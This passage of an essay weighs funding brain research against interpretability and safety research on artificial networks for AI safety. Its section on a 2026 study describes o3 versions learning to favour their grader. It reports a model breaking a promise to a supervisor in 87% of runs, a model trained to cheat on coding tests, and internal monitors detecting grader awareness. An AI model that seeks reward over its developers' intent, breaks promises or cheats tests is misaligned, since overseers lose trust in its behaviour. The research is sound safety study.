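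The nine days saved by the grant matter only if the moratorium collapses during them. Suppose emulations take *T* = 12 months to build, the grant saves *Δ* = 0.3 months, and the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The probability that the grant makes the difference is then roughly *hΔe*^(−*hT*). This is highest when the moratorium lasts 12 months on average. In that case, the moratorium has a 37% chance of surviving for a year and, if it does, a 2.5% chance of collapsing in the next nine days, so the grant has a 0.9% chance of making the difference. Since the timing is unlikely to be this favorable, djbinder lowers the estimate to 0.3%.

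The rest is multiplication:

1. Emulations have a 10% chance of being useful in principle.
2. If they are, there is a 10% chance that world politics permits a moratorium. Together these give a 1% chance of a world in which emulations could help.
3. In that world, getting them before the moratorium collapses reduces existential risk by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a reduction of ten percentage points.
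4. The grant's expected benefit is 1% × 0.3% × 1,000, or 0.03 basis points.

That is a reduction of three in a million for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. With eight billion people alive, this means about 24,000 lives saved in expectation, at roughly $4,200 each. That is better than "0.3 basis points" sounds, but the grant has to be compared with other ways of making AI safer. djbinder judges it probably not cost-effective, without giving an exact threshold. The estimate is 1.5 basis points per billion for a $10 million grant, which might meet the threshold, and only 0.05 for a $1 billion grant.

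Several of these inputs are little more than guesses. Changing them gives very different answers:

| Assumption for a $100 million grant | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| As in the memo | 0.3 |
| The moratorium lasts exactly as long as suits the grant | 0.9 |
| The grant saves one month | 1 |
| A moratorium is 50% likely | 1.5 |
| Emulations are 50% likely to be useful | 1.5 |
| The last three together | 25 |

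The ten-percentage-point reduction is already generous, so there is less room to raise it. The two 10% guesses matter most, and discoveries about brains won't show whether governments can agree on a moratorium.

### Where the estimate could be too low

The nine days (0.3 months) in the table may be the weakest number. djbinder assumes that researchers can't usefully work out the learning rules before AI is nearly at AGI. But according to the memo, a million measurements on neurons grown in dishes would cost about $100 million, take about a year, and might be enough if scientists can study each type of neuron separately. If that worked, it could remove several months from the critical path. Even a 10% chance of saving three months gives an expected saving of 0.3 months, the same as the table's figure, and a funder who thinks success is likelier should use a higher estimate. However, the rules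 may depend heavily on context, in which case researchers could need 100 million measurements or more, at a cost of $5–10 billion.

An earlier pause would also change the estimate. The memo's moratorium begins after AGI exists, so that AI can do most of the science. If governments stopped AI development before then, human scientists would have to do that work over decades, and $100 million might bring emulation forward by a year. The best-case probability depends on the time saved as a share of the time needed. One year out of 20 is 5%, compared with 2.5% for nine days out of 12 months, so the benefit only doubles. If the pause is long and secure, emulations will arrive before it ends even without the grant, so the grant makes no difference to the risk.

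The estimates assume roughly today's funding for emulation, probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, but funding could grow far beyond that. djbinder accepts that spending on the scale of AI, in the hundreds of billions, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but thinks it unlikely before AGI. One per cent of that sum would pay for Schons's mouse. However, fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and new laboratories take years to hire and train staff. If AGI is less than five years away, even a billion dollars would probably achieve almost nothing.

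Finally, the research might pay off before anyone finishes an emulation. Critics of the field worry about this, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats partial progress as the dangerous part. But djbinder agrees that if brain research reveals something useful about reward circuits, the finding would be available long before a completed emulation. The low estimate for emulation therefore doesn't count against mapping a hypothalamus. A funder can pay for work on reward circuits directly, without buying 16,000 microscopes.

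## Why studying artificial networks directly may be the better use of effort

A funder could also leave brains alone and pay people to study AI systems themselves. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The systems that someone has to make safe are artificial neural networks.
2. Researchers can read, change, copy and rerun every part of an artificial network at little cost.
3. What they learn applies immediately to the systems that companies are building.
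4. So a given sum buys more safety there than it would in brain research.

The premises are mostly true. Even the brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects would be software that its developers could inspect. The conclusion is weaker because it assumes that access to a network leads to understanding it, and that understanding is the main thing AI safety lacks.

### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

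Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, studies what goes on inside artificial networks. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he says he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's. The table compares his main points with what neuroscientists can currently do.

| Task | In an artificial network | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | Every neuron, for millions of inputs, without noise | At best about 1.4% of a mouse's neurons at once |
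| Find the strength of a connection | Read the stored weight | Guess from a wiring map that mostly leaves it out |
| Test what a neuron does | Switch it off, set it to any value, or edit one connection | Silence or activate cells with light |
| Check a colleague's result | Use an exact copy of the same network | Use another animal, with different neurons |

Olah also describes a way to separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely coincides with its firing. A researcher starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The final image contains what made the neuron fire more, so the researcher can tell whether the neuron detects a whole dog's head or only an ear. Other researchers have removed features from a game-playing agent so that it could no longer detect one kind of enemy, without damaging its other skills.

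One item on the list, the small number of neurons to study, is out of date. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of an image classifier, few enough for a small team to study them all, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. Nobody can study every neuron in a leading language model. Its neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have to look for patterns across many neurons at once.

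Studying artificial networks also has an ethical advantage, because nobody has to decide whether a result justifies an animal's suffering. Olah thinks people should still ask at what point the networks themselves might deserve moral consideration.

### An experiment on 144 copies of a model

Models with different motives can earn the same reward. One may try to please the automated process that scores its answers, while another tries to do what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

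Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run for capabilities that included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version and trained every copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who wanted the opposite style. A paired copy was trained on documents with those preferences swapped.

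Suppose *R*(A, B) is how often a copy writes code in style A after learning that the grader wants A and users want B. The grader's influence is then

*R*(A, B) − *R*(B, A),

where the second term is how often the twin writes style A after learning that the grader wants B and users want A. If the difference is positive, the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set users against the grader, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that users want it too. (The published results convert the rates to log-odds, so that a change from 95% to 99% isn't mistaken for a small one.)

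The team repeated this for three features of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. This required 144 retrained models. They ran each model about 300 times on each of 14 coding tests, for a total of roughly 600,000 runs. On average, the grader's influence grew during training, whichever authority it was paired with. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

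In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its assignment. The latest version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing, but only 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The 87% is close to the rate before the model had read any of the documents, so the documents mostly taught the latest version when honesty would earn reward.

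The method has limits. All the evidence about the growth of reward-seeking comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, so if it found nothing in another model, they wouldn't know whether there was nothing to find or the documents were inadequate. As a check, they built models to favour one particular authority, and the method usually identified the right one. It did worst with a model they had trained to please users.

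No neuroscientist could do anything like this with an animal. They would have to save the state of one vole at four ages, make 36 copies each time, and give the two copies in each pair opposite beliefs about what earns food.

The experiment also didn't require anyone to explain what individual neurons do. Copying and retraining a network can reveal its motives even if nobody can interpret its weights, so the case for studying AI directly doesn't depend entirely on interpretability.

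This approach depends on access to the models, though. OpenAI controls the saved versions of o3, and an OpenAI researcher did most of the training for the study. Outsiders without such a partner have to use models with public weights, but they can still do a lot with those. Højmark and colleagues ran their method on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and on a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. For one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

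### A chip that neuroscience couldn't explain

In 2017, Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a chip that powered early Apple and Commodore computers, and their study is a warning to both fields. They had its complete wiring diagram, and a simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. They analysed this data as if it had come from a brain.

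"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. When the transistors were disabled one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped exactly one game. Those 186 belong to general-purpose circuits, such as the ones that add numbers, even though the test makes each look specific to one game.

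The other methods misled in similar ways:

- Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as neurons in the visual cortex might, but had no direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms that looked like brain waves. They were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test for influence between areas got some connections right and missed others that any engineer knows about.
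- A search for the main patterns in the chip's overall activity did find its clock signal, which reveals little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data isn't enough to understand a system. This is discouraging for brain research, which has much worse data about something far more complicated. The wiring diagram of the microprocessor they studied made an accurate simulation possible, but only because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, which nobody knows for most neurons.

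The result is almost as discouraging for anyone relying on access to artificial networks to understand them. Jonas and Kording could record, disable and rerun everything on the chip, and they still fell short of understanding it. They suggest that the most obvious help would have been a better theory, because someone who knows that chips contain adders can look for one. This favours Byrnes, who at least has a theory about what to look for in the hypothalamus. Jonas and Kording also used standard methods rather naively, so the study doesn't prove that better methods would fail.

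Mathematical results suggest that some of the difficulty of understanding neural circuits is unavoidable. According to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of neurons. A network the size of the worm's, with about 300 neurons, has 2^300 combinations of neurons to silence, which is a 91-digit number. Real networks may be much easier to understand than the worst case. But researchers have also found "localization illusions" in artificial networks, where changing one part makes it seem to perform a function that it doesn't.

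### What interpretability had achieved by late 2026

Much of the recent progress in interpretability comes from the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into a short list of active features, many of which match concepts people can name. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They could also turn features up or down. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's conference diary, describes a version of Claude that brought every conversation back to the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up the activity linked to the bridge.

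Højmark and colleagues review two newer results from Anthropic that bear directly on motives. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that the model represents easily cheated tasks differently from other tasks, and that the difference grows during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Brain researchers hope to do roughly the same with a vole by finding the internal basis of a motive, suppressing it and observing the effect.

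But complete explanations exist only for much simpler behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the circuits that GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, uses to continue a repeated pattern or pick the right name in a sentence. The review reports a "substantial gap" between this and explaining planning or deception in the leading models. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) also notes that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance.

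Even the lists of features can be unreliable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders and a related tool on five families of open models with up to about two billion parameters. They recorded the 20 most active features for a sentence, then compared them with the top 20 after rewording the sentence while trying to preserve its meaning. Averaged over a model's layers, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features in place, and rephrasing the whole sentence left roughly 5 to 14, depending on the model and tool. In one example, a synonym changed the main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, and a safety check based on those features would have let a dangerous request through.

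Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed after 21% of the one-word swaps. Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to withstand rewording, which reduced its maximum provable error by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

The speed of this correction is an argument for working on artificial networks. One team found a fault in a widely used tool, measured it, and tested a partial repair in a single paper. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also argues that the field has good feedback loops, because researchers can measure their progress towards full understanding and still have much room to improve on those measures. Some people doubt that full understanding is the right aim, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe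 a growing debate between ambitious and pragmatic approaches in a field whose 2025 workshop drew over 600 people.

Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss, which matter most for safety. They also list transfer to other kinds of network as an open problem. So premise 3 is weaker than it looks. Findings apply immediately to the model they came from, but they may need redoing for the next model, and much of the work could become useless if companies adopt a new design. By contrast, a correct account of how voles bond would still be correct in 2040.

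None of this makes brains the better choice overall. Researchers lack a full understanding of artificial networks despite complete access, and neuroscientists lack both.

### What to reward

Examining a network's internals can show that it has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards, but not what the grader should have rewarded instead. The research on the brain's reward circuits aims to work out what to reward, and that is the best reason to spend AI safety money on brain research.

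Access to artificial networks does help a little. Researchers could train many versions of a model with different rewards, then use internal monitors and tests like the promise experiment to see which version has the best motives. But they would still have to think of rewards worth trying. Training away a fault could also teach the model only what its graders check. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training could change a model's expectations about what earns reward without changing what it pursues.

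Brains are the only known example of general intelligence with prosocial motives. *Neuroscience and Alignment*, a LessWrong post, bases its case for brain research on this. It argues that making AI accept correction requires hard philosophy that few people can do, and that controlling AI requires predicting inherently unpredictable systems. Giving AI human values, it argues, can instead be ordinary science because researchers have a working example to study.

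The post expresses the hope that human values, or whatever generates them, form a part of the brain that researchers can understand separately. According to the post, if they don't, ordinary training will always leave out something essential, only brain emulations will be aligned, and neuroscience will be even more necessary. But an AI could be honest and accept correction without computing morality the way a brain does, so it might be safe even if human values can't be separated from the rest of the brain.

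One reader objected that human moral reasoning fits human life the way a puddle fits its hole, because social pressure and physical limits, including the size of our brains, constantly shape it. The reader suggested that the same reasoning might take a different shape in a brain 357 times larger. The post's writer replied that most people would find it hard to lose the drive not to kill their friends and family for something meaningless. The writer added that finding the conditions that keep our values in place may be difficult, but that it is a technical problem, not a philosophical one.

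The reply is plausible for friends and family, but a powerful AI would also have to care about several billion strangers. Human kindness is least reliable toward strangers, even in people with normal-sized brains.

Another reader preferred to look for structures inside AI systems that act like values and steer those structures according to people's preferences. This method would be easier to develop because it wouldn't also have to work on brains. The writer thought it would succeed only if alignment is fairly easy, because an AI might not contain anything close enough to human values to steer. Their views on neuroscience therefore differ largely because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

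When this reader pointed out that artificial networks are easier to experiment on, the writer, a defender of neuroscience, agreed and gave that as the reason for working on machine learning instead of brains. But the writer also said that neuroscience would be the better choice given a suitable laboratory and the right skills. A funder with $150 million can buy a laboratory that one researcher with a computer can't, so the writer's choice isn't much of a guide for funders.

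It seems sensible to spend money already set aside for AI safety on artificial networks by default, and to ask researchers proposing a brain project which question it could answer that network research can't. "What should we reward?" is a good answer, but "How do large networks represent concepts?" isn't, because researchers can study that sooner and more cheaply in a language model. How firmly funders should keep to this default also depends on when AGI arrives.

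### Shared methods, separate people

Research on brains and research on artificial networks can each help the other. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard methods work, and should test them on artificial networks first. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, written by a neuroscientist, suggests that interpretability methods could also extract facts about biological brains from models trained on scientific data.

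Brain research has also helped people study AI in at least one important case. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for inspecting AI, back to work on "sparse coding" in the 1990s, which began partly as an attempt to explain how the visual cortex represents images. But this contribution took almost 30 years, and nobody had planned it. A funder can reasonably expect more unplanned contributions like this one, but not by 2030.

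Moving researchers between the fields may be harder than moving methods. In 2026 Olah gave a keynote by video to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference with 1,366 attendees. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, he told them they had "two to three years" to influence the impact of AI and asked them to help understand language models. He also argued that if scientists can't understand these models, they probably can't understand the brain.

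The audience wasn't persuaded, and an openly hostile question drew applause. The neuroscientist who wrote the account accepted Olah's technical points but thought he had misjudged the audience. Most people who want to understand intelligence in general have already moved to AI, where there is more money. Those still in neuroscience tend to care about brains and animals for their own sake, as does the writer, who would still rather study the intelligence of worms.

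Funding a brain project draws fewer researchers away from work on artificial networks than it might seem, because many of the people who would map a hypothalamus would never have worked on language models. But a philanthropist can quickly move money from one field to the other.

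## Whether brain research speeds up dangerous AI more than it helps safety

Brain research that finishes in time to influence AI could make it more dangerous, which would be worse than finishing too late and wasting money. If neuroscientists discover how the cortex learns before anyone discovers what makes people care about each other, AI developers could build a machine that learns as well as a person does but has none of the motives that make most people safe to live with.

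Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *Cause Area*, a proposal to fund brain technology on this principle, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sorting projects this way is hard because the same tool can often protect or harm. According to the proposal, scanners might one day detect moral judgements that people haven't voiced, which would give AI developers better data on human values. Authoritarian governments could use similar technology to monitor their citizens' values.

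### Decode the drives first

Byrnes applies the principle to his two subsystems. He wants scientists to decode the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex and other learning regions later, ideally much later. If the order were reversed, people would be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI without knowing how to give them something like compassion, even if they wanted to.

He also wants the cortex to stay mysterious for as long as possible, because later AGI leaves more time for alignment research. He considered that, with a delay, AGI might come from some unrelated kind of AI instead, and that politics or computer security might get better or worse in the meantime, but these possibilities didn't sway him strongly in either direction.

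Byrnes complains that neuroscientists are working in the wrong order. By his estimate, almost all of the best researchers who are skilled in AI and algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They are interested only in the few parts of the brainstem that send teaching signals to these learning regions. They want to know how a reward changes what the brain has learned, but Byrnes's question is how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it is so uniform, so researchers would probably decode it first even if they split their effort equally.

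Byrnes thinks a whole-brain wiring map would add little to this risk, even though it includes the cortex, because such a map mostly records what one animal has learned. He adds that some laboratory with a small grant has probably already measured anything a huge project would measure about a patch of cortex.

That argument is good for a single map of an adult brain but weaker for a series of maps from similar animals at different stages of learning, which could show what learning changes. IFP's five brains wouldn't form such a series, but if mapping becomes cheap, anyone could make one.

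Both the danger and the benefit depend on Byrnes being right about where AGI will come from. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still holds that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that it is more powerful than language models. If language models become AGI, nobody will need the cortex's algorithm to build it. A funder who doubts his view should therefore discount the danger as well as the benefit.

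### Why an unfinished emulation could be worse than none

Whole brain emulation can't leave out the cortex, so it faces a stronger version of the objection. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) is an essay by TsviBT, a LessWrong user. TsviBT thinks a finished emulation would be very good for humanity, but that research towards one is harmful by default, for three reasons:

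1. Researchers will produce partial brain emulations long before a complete one.
2. AI developers will take these over and use them to make AI more capable.
3. Most of the benefit comes only when the emulation is nearly complete.

A partial brain emulation is a computer model of some of what makes human brains powerful. It doesn't have to think or speak. A very accurate long-term model of one neuron would count.

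The first premise is hard to dispute. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, fast electrical signals are easier to model than slow chemical changes, and small brains are easier to scan than large ones. A project could skip the partial stage only if it had no useful data for most of its life and then got all of it at once. TsviBT can imagine this, for example if a team spent years building a scanner that suddenly worked, but considers it very unlikely.

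The second premise depends partly on how a team would deal with missing data. If nobody has measured how a neuron changes over several hours, the team would be tempted to use machine learning to train a substitute until the whole model works. Training something to be useful is much easier than training it to be human, so each substitute tends to make the model more capable and less like a person. AI companies would also learn from this work how to do the same thing. They could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it as they train other networks.

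The third premise is that a crude emulation could do little. An emulation without the brain's learning rules might stay accurate for 30 seconds, and TsviBT expects it to be about as useful as a language model. One reader imagined a large organisation of copies passing work to one another, and asked how long each copy would have to stay accurate for the organisation to save the world within five years. TsviBT was quite sceptical that 30 minutes would be enough, found five or ten hours somewhat plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough.

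From these premises, TsviBT concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be "quite bad". The percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that good intentions don't help much, because a sincere project that stalls halfway still leaves behind methods that could speed up dangerous AI.

Researchers could try to avoid speeding up dangerous AI by doing all their work in secret, but it would take many people many years, and TsviBT doubts they could keep it from leaking. They could also try to copy the brain without understanding it. That would mean giving up most of the shortcuts that make emulation seem possible, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful piece of one.

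Another reader replied that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies have no trouble making their systems more capable without brain research. TsviBT pointed out a tension between this and the plan for an emulated person to become intelligent enough to protect everyone from dangerous AI. That plan requires human brains to have some ability that AI still lacks, and a partial emulation would put that ability within the companies' reach.

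This is a good reply to anyone who expects an emulation to outthink other AI. It doesn't answer someone who wants an emulation for its trustworthiness, which doesn't require any ability that the companies lack. But an emulation that needs about 20,000 chips to think at human speed would have to be extremely trustworthy to be worth running.

Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to arrive before emulation, because anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could build a simpler machine on the same principles. But he thinks that if complete human wiring maps already existed, emulation might arrive only slightly later, and good secrecy might then give emulations a few years before other brain-like AGI appeared. He lists several reasons this might fail. For example, the natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might be so different from the way the brain runs them that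 nobody could transfer a person's memories without losing some.

### Who wants the brain's algorithms

AI developers will take over partial emulations only if they want what is in them. At least two well-funded groups do.

One is the startup Flourish. In June, Deutscher (2026) covered its funding in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. TsviBT quotes a neuroscientist at Flourish who wants to collect brain data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm".

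The other is the Astera Institute. Astera (2025) launched a neuroscience programme with more than $600 million over ten years, led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. Two months later, its co-founder McCaleb (2026) announced over $1 billion over the next decade for brain-inspired AGI, with Dileep George leading the work. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns and reasons. His team wants to build systems that learn continuously, as people do.

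It isn't clear whether the $1 billion includes the $600 million. Even if it does, Flourish and Astera together have $1.5 billion, ten times what IFP wants for its wiring maps.

Astera gives safety as one reason for its brain research. McCaleb argues that nobody knows how to keep the goals of current AI systems in line with human values when circumstances change, and that systems based on the brain could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". But Astera's research plans include little on where good motives come from. *Understanding and engineering consciousness* lists five areas of work, covering how the brain represents objects, thoughts and the self, how its regions connect, and how to read and write experience. Motivation appears only once, in a question about how the self acquires it. The work meant to guide Astera's AI team concerns the brain's model of the world.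 Byrnes's view of the brain implies that studying this model before motivation is mostly the wrong order.

Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is seeking a more powerful kind of AI describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken, like environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power. He was describing the field in general and did not name Astera.

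Astera also promises to publish its results, data, code and methods as they become available, and says it would be "delighted if others take our ideas and build on them". If its scientists find a useful learning algorithm, AI companies will be able to use it from the published work.

Some supporters of emulation hope for a similar transfer, which is what TsviBT fears. In the essay for Asimov Press, Schons describes emulations as tools for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

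All this money supports the second premise, but it also means that one more grant could do less harm. If Flourish or Astera will find the cortex's algorithm anyway, a new dataset can only make that happen sooner. TsviBT replies that a determined team working on a project most people don't believe in might discover what the others would have missed. But TsviBT also says emulation would make more sense if someone had already worked out the dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet built a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and it might be worth racing to finish.

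### One day for $100 million

The only numerical estimate of the harm comes from djbinder's memo. It calculates how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research beforehand:

acceleration in years = *F* × $100 million ÷ *S*

Here *F* is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and *S* is the world's yearly spending on neuroscience that might be relevant to AI. djbinder takes *F* to be 3% and *S* to be $1–2 billion, so the grant is about 7% of a year's spending. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days. The arrival date of AGI cancels out, much as it did in the memo's estimate of the grant's benefit.

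The 3% is a judgement based on history and spending. Of 20 major innovations in deep learning, djbinder counts two that owe a lot to neuroscience (artificial neural networks and the convolutional networks used for images), five with a weak connection to it, and 13 with none, including the transformer behind today's language models. Neuroscience's contribution over the past five years seems negligible. Companies also spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research, and they would be misallocating a lot of it if neuroscience were a much better source of ideas.

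djbinder also considers a sudden breakthrough. If there is a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight, and that insight saves five years, the expected saving is one year in ten. That corresponds to an *F* of 10%, the figure behind the high estimate.

The spending figure is unreliable because the memo gives $1–2 billion a year in one place, $2–4 billion in another, and about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience in a third. Across these figures, the central estimate varies from 0.3 to 2.2 days.

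A more serious problem is that the formula assumes a dollar spent on emulation contributes as much to AI as the average neuroscience dollar. TsviBT argues that emulation is unusually dangerous because it has to uncover the algorithms that make brains intelligent. If an emulation dollar contributes ten times as much, the estimate rises to eight days. The historical record doesn't settle this either. TsviBT accepts that few ideas have passed from brains to AI, but says this is because neuroscientists haven't yet discovered much worth taking.

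djbinder calls the acceleration "essentially negligible". As a length of time it is, but the same memo estimates that the grant would reduce existential risk by only 0.03 basis points, or three in a million. Suppose delaying AGI by a year would cut that risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then add about 0.22 basis points, seven times the benefit. The grant breaks even only if a year's delay is worth about 0.14 percentage points, and anyone worried enough about AI to fund emulation for safety reasons probably values a year more highly than that. On the most favourable assumptions considered earlier, the benefit is 2.5 basis points and easily outweighs the harm. But on the memo's own central figures, emulation research looks somewhat worse than useless.

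### Delaying AGI or solving alignment

Byrnes commented on the essay that he mostly agreed with it, and that if he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess that it was harmful. But he objected to judging such research as a category. He wanted to look at each project and ask what people could learn from it.

He suggested that the real disagreement might be between delaying AGI for as long as possible and trying to solve alignment. Both of them want both, but they would trade one for the other at very different rates. Suppose a project raises the chance of solving alignment by *a* percentage points and brings AGI forward by *t* years, and each year of delay reduces the risk by *d* percentage points. If solving alignment removes the risk, the project is worthwhile when

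*a* > *t* × *d*.

TsviBT gives an example, which may use "straw numbers", of a project that shortens a 30-year pause by two years but raises the chance of solving alignment within ten years by 0.1 points. The project does more harm than good if each year of the pause is worth more than 0.05 points. Byrnes thinks the wiring maps he wants would shorten the pause by much less and raise the chance of solving alignment by much more.

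They disagree about *a* partly because they disagree about what alignment requires. TsviBT accepts that work on reward functions is probably safe and worth someone's time, but expects it to fail, partly because it is safe in that it avoids the core of how intelligence works. In TsviBT's view, such research can't explain what keeps a mind's values stable as the mind becomes more intelligent. TsviBT argues elsewhere that any highly capable mind must have a source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep change, which the mind's values have to survive.

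Byrnes considers this standard impossible to meet and unnecessary. Each generation hands the world to the next without knowing what it will decide, and parents don't think they have failed just because they can't prove that their grandchildren's values will be stable. TsviBT replied that we know the next generation will have human values because they will be human, but we have no such assurance about a newly designed mind. The reply is fair, but it also helps explain why Byrnes wants to study the parts of the brain that give humans their values.

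The disagreement over *d* is about whether a long delay is possible. TsviBT thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly, even if they couldn't stop it forever. Byrnes thinks this is extraordinarily unlikely. He points out that basic research that might lead to cheap uranium enrichment or home-made plagues is still legal everywhere, and that nobody has the job of checking it. He also expects researchers who work on alternatives to language models to present themselves as allies of the people calling for a pause.

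Their timelines also differ, which complicates the usual objection that brain research will take too long. TsviBT thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away. That would give brain research plenty of time to finish, but TsviBT opposes much of it anyway because there is more time to lose if it speeds up AI. Byrnes thinks the chance that AGI is over 20 years away is somewhat below 50%.

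### Telling safe projects from dangerous ones

Even if a safe and useful brain project exists, TsviBT doubts that funders can recognise it, because many people have promised a lot of alignment progress for a small acceleration of AI, and grantmakers who believed them ended up paying for harmful work. TsviBT compares funders to buyers at a used-car lot, who should shop elsewhere if they can't tell which car is good, even though the lot probably has one.

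Byrnes calls this an overreaction. He argues that the risk of speeding up AI should weigh heavily against research but not automatically rule it out, because almost any published alignment work carries some of that risk. His example is a paper on logical induction that TsviBT co-wrote. TsviBT agreed that the paper fails the standard and said that in hindsight it probably shouldn't have been published.

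Byrnes proposes a more practical test, which a result passes if developers could build AGI without it. If they do need the result, somebody will find it before AGI arrives anyway, so publishing it early gains little for safety and may speed up AI. Good reward functions pass because developers could build AGI without them.

The test gives quite different answers for the projects considered so far:

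| Project | What it could teach someone building AGI |
|---|---|
| Map the hypothalamus and brainstem | Little, since these circuits mostly set drives |
| Map a whole mouse brain | Some details of the cortex, and cheaper ways to map any brain |
| Measure how neurons in dishes change as they learn | Some of the brain's learning rules |
| Emulate a whole human brain | The learning rules and a working model that uses them |

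The dish experiments looked like one of the better uses of emulation funding, but they work by uncovering the rules that Byrnes and TsviBT would both rather not uncover for now.

A funder could reduce the risk from wiring maps by paying to map only the hypothalamus and brainstem, and not the cortex. This would also cost less, though researchers would miss some of the connections between the drives and what the animal has learned. It wouldn't fully satisfy TsviBT, because a cheap method for mapping a hypothalamus would work just as well on a cortex, and Flourish could afford to use it.

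## How neglected safety-motivated neuroscience is

Flourish and Astera together have at least $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI and the neuroscience behind it. People who study brains mainly to make AI safer have far less, and some of them see this shortage as a reason to fund their work.

Neglectedness means how little money and labour a problem receives compared with what it could use well. Early money usually buys more than late money, because the first funders pick the best projects and later ones have to choose from what is left. A common simplification is that the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, *S*:

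benefit = *k* ln *S*

An extra dollar is then worth *k*/*S*, where *S* is the field's budget and *k* reflects how much good it does to raise that budget by a given percentage. If two fields have the same *k* and one has a hundredth of the other's budget, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

But *k* can be tiny. Hardly anyone funds perpetual motion machines, but they are still a bad investment. What a funder counts in *S* also matters a great deal. The world spends about $30 billion a year on neuroscience, hundreds of millions on large-scale brain mapping and recording, and perhaps $10 million on brain research chosen for AI safety.

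### All of neuroscience

The $30 billion figure is from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* Most of the money pays for work on diseases, and about a third comes from the NIH. Mesa (2025) added up the agency's neuroscience grants in *Establishing a baseline* and found that they grew from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024. This total is rough. According to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), such categories overlap, include clinical and social research as well as basic science, and play no direct part in how the agency sets its budget.

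Neuroscience also has too many researchers to be called neglected. Hamilton (2025) reported for NPR that about 20,000 brain scientists would attend the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in San Diego.

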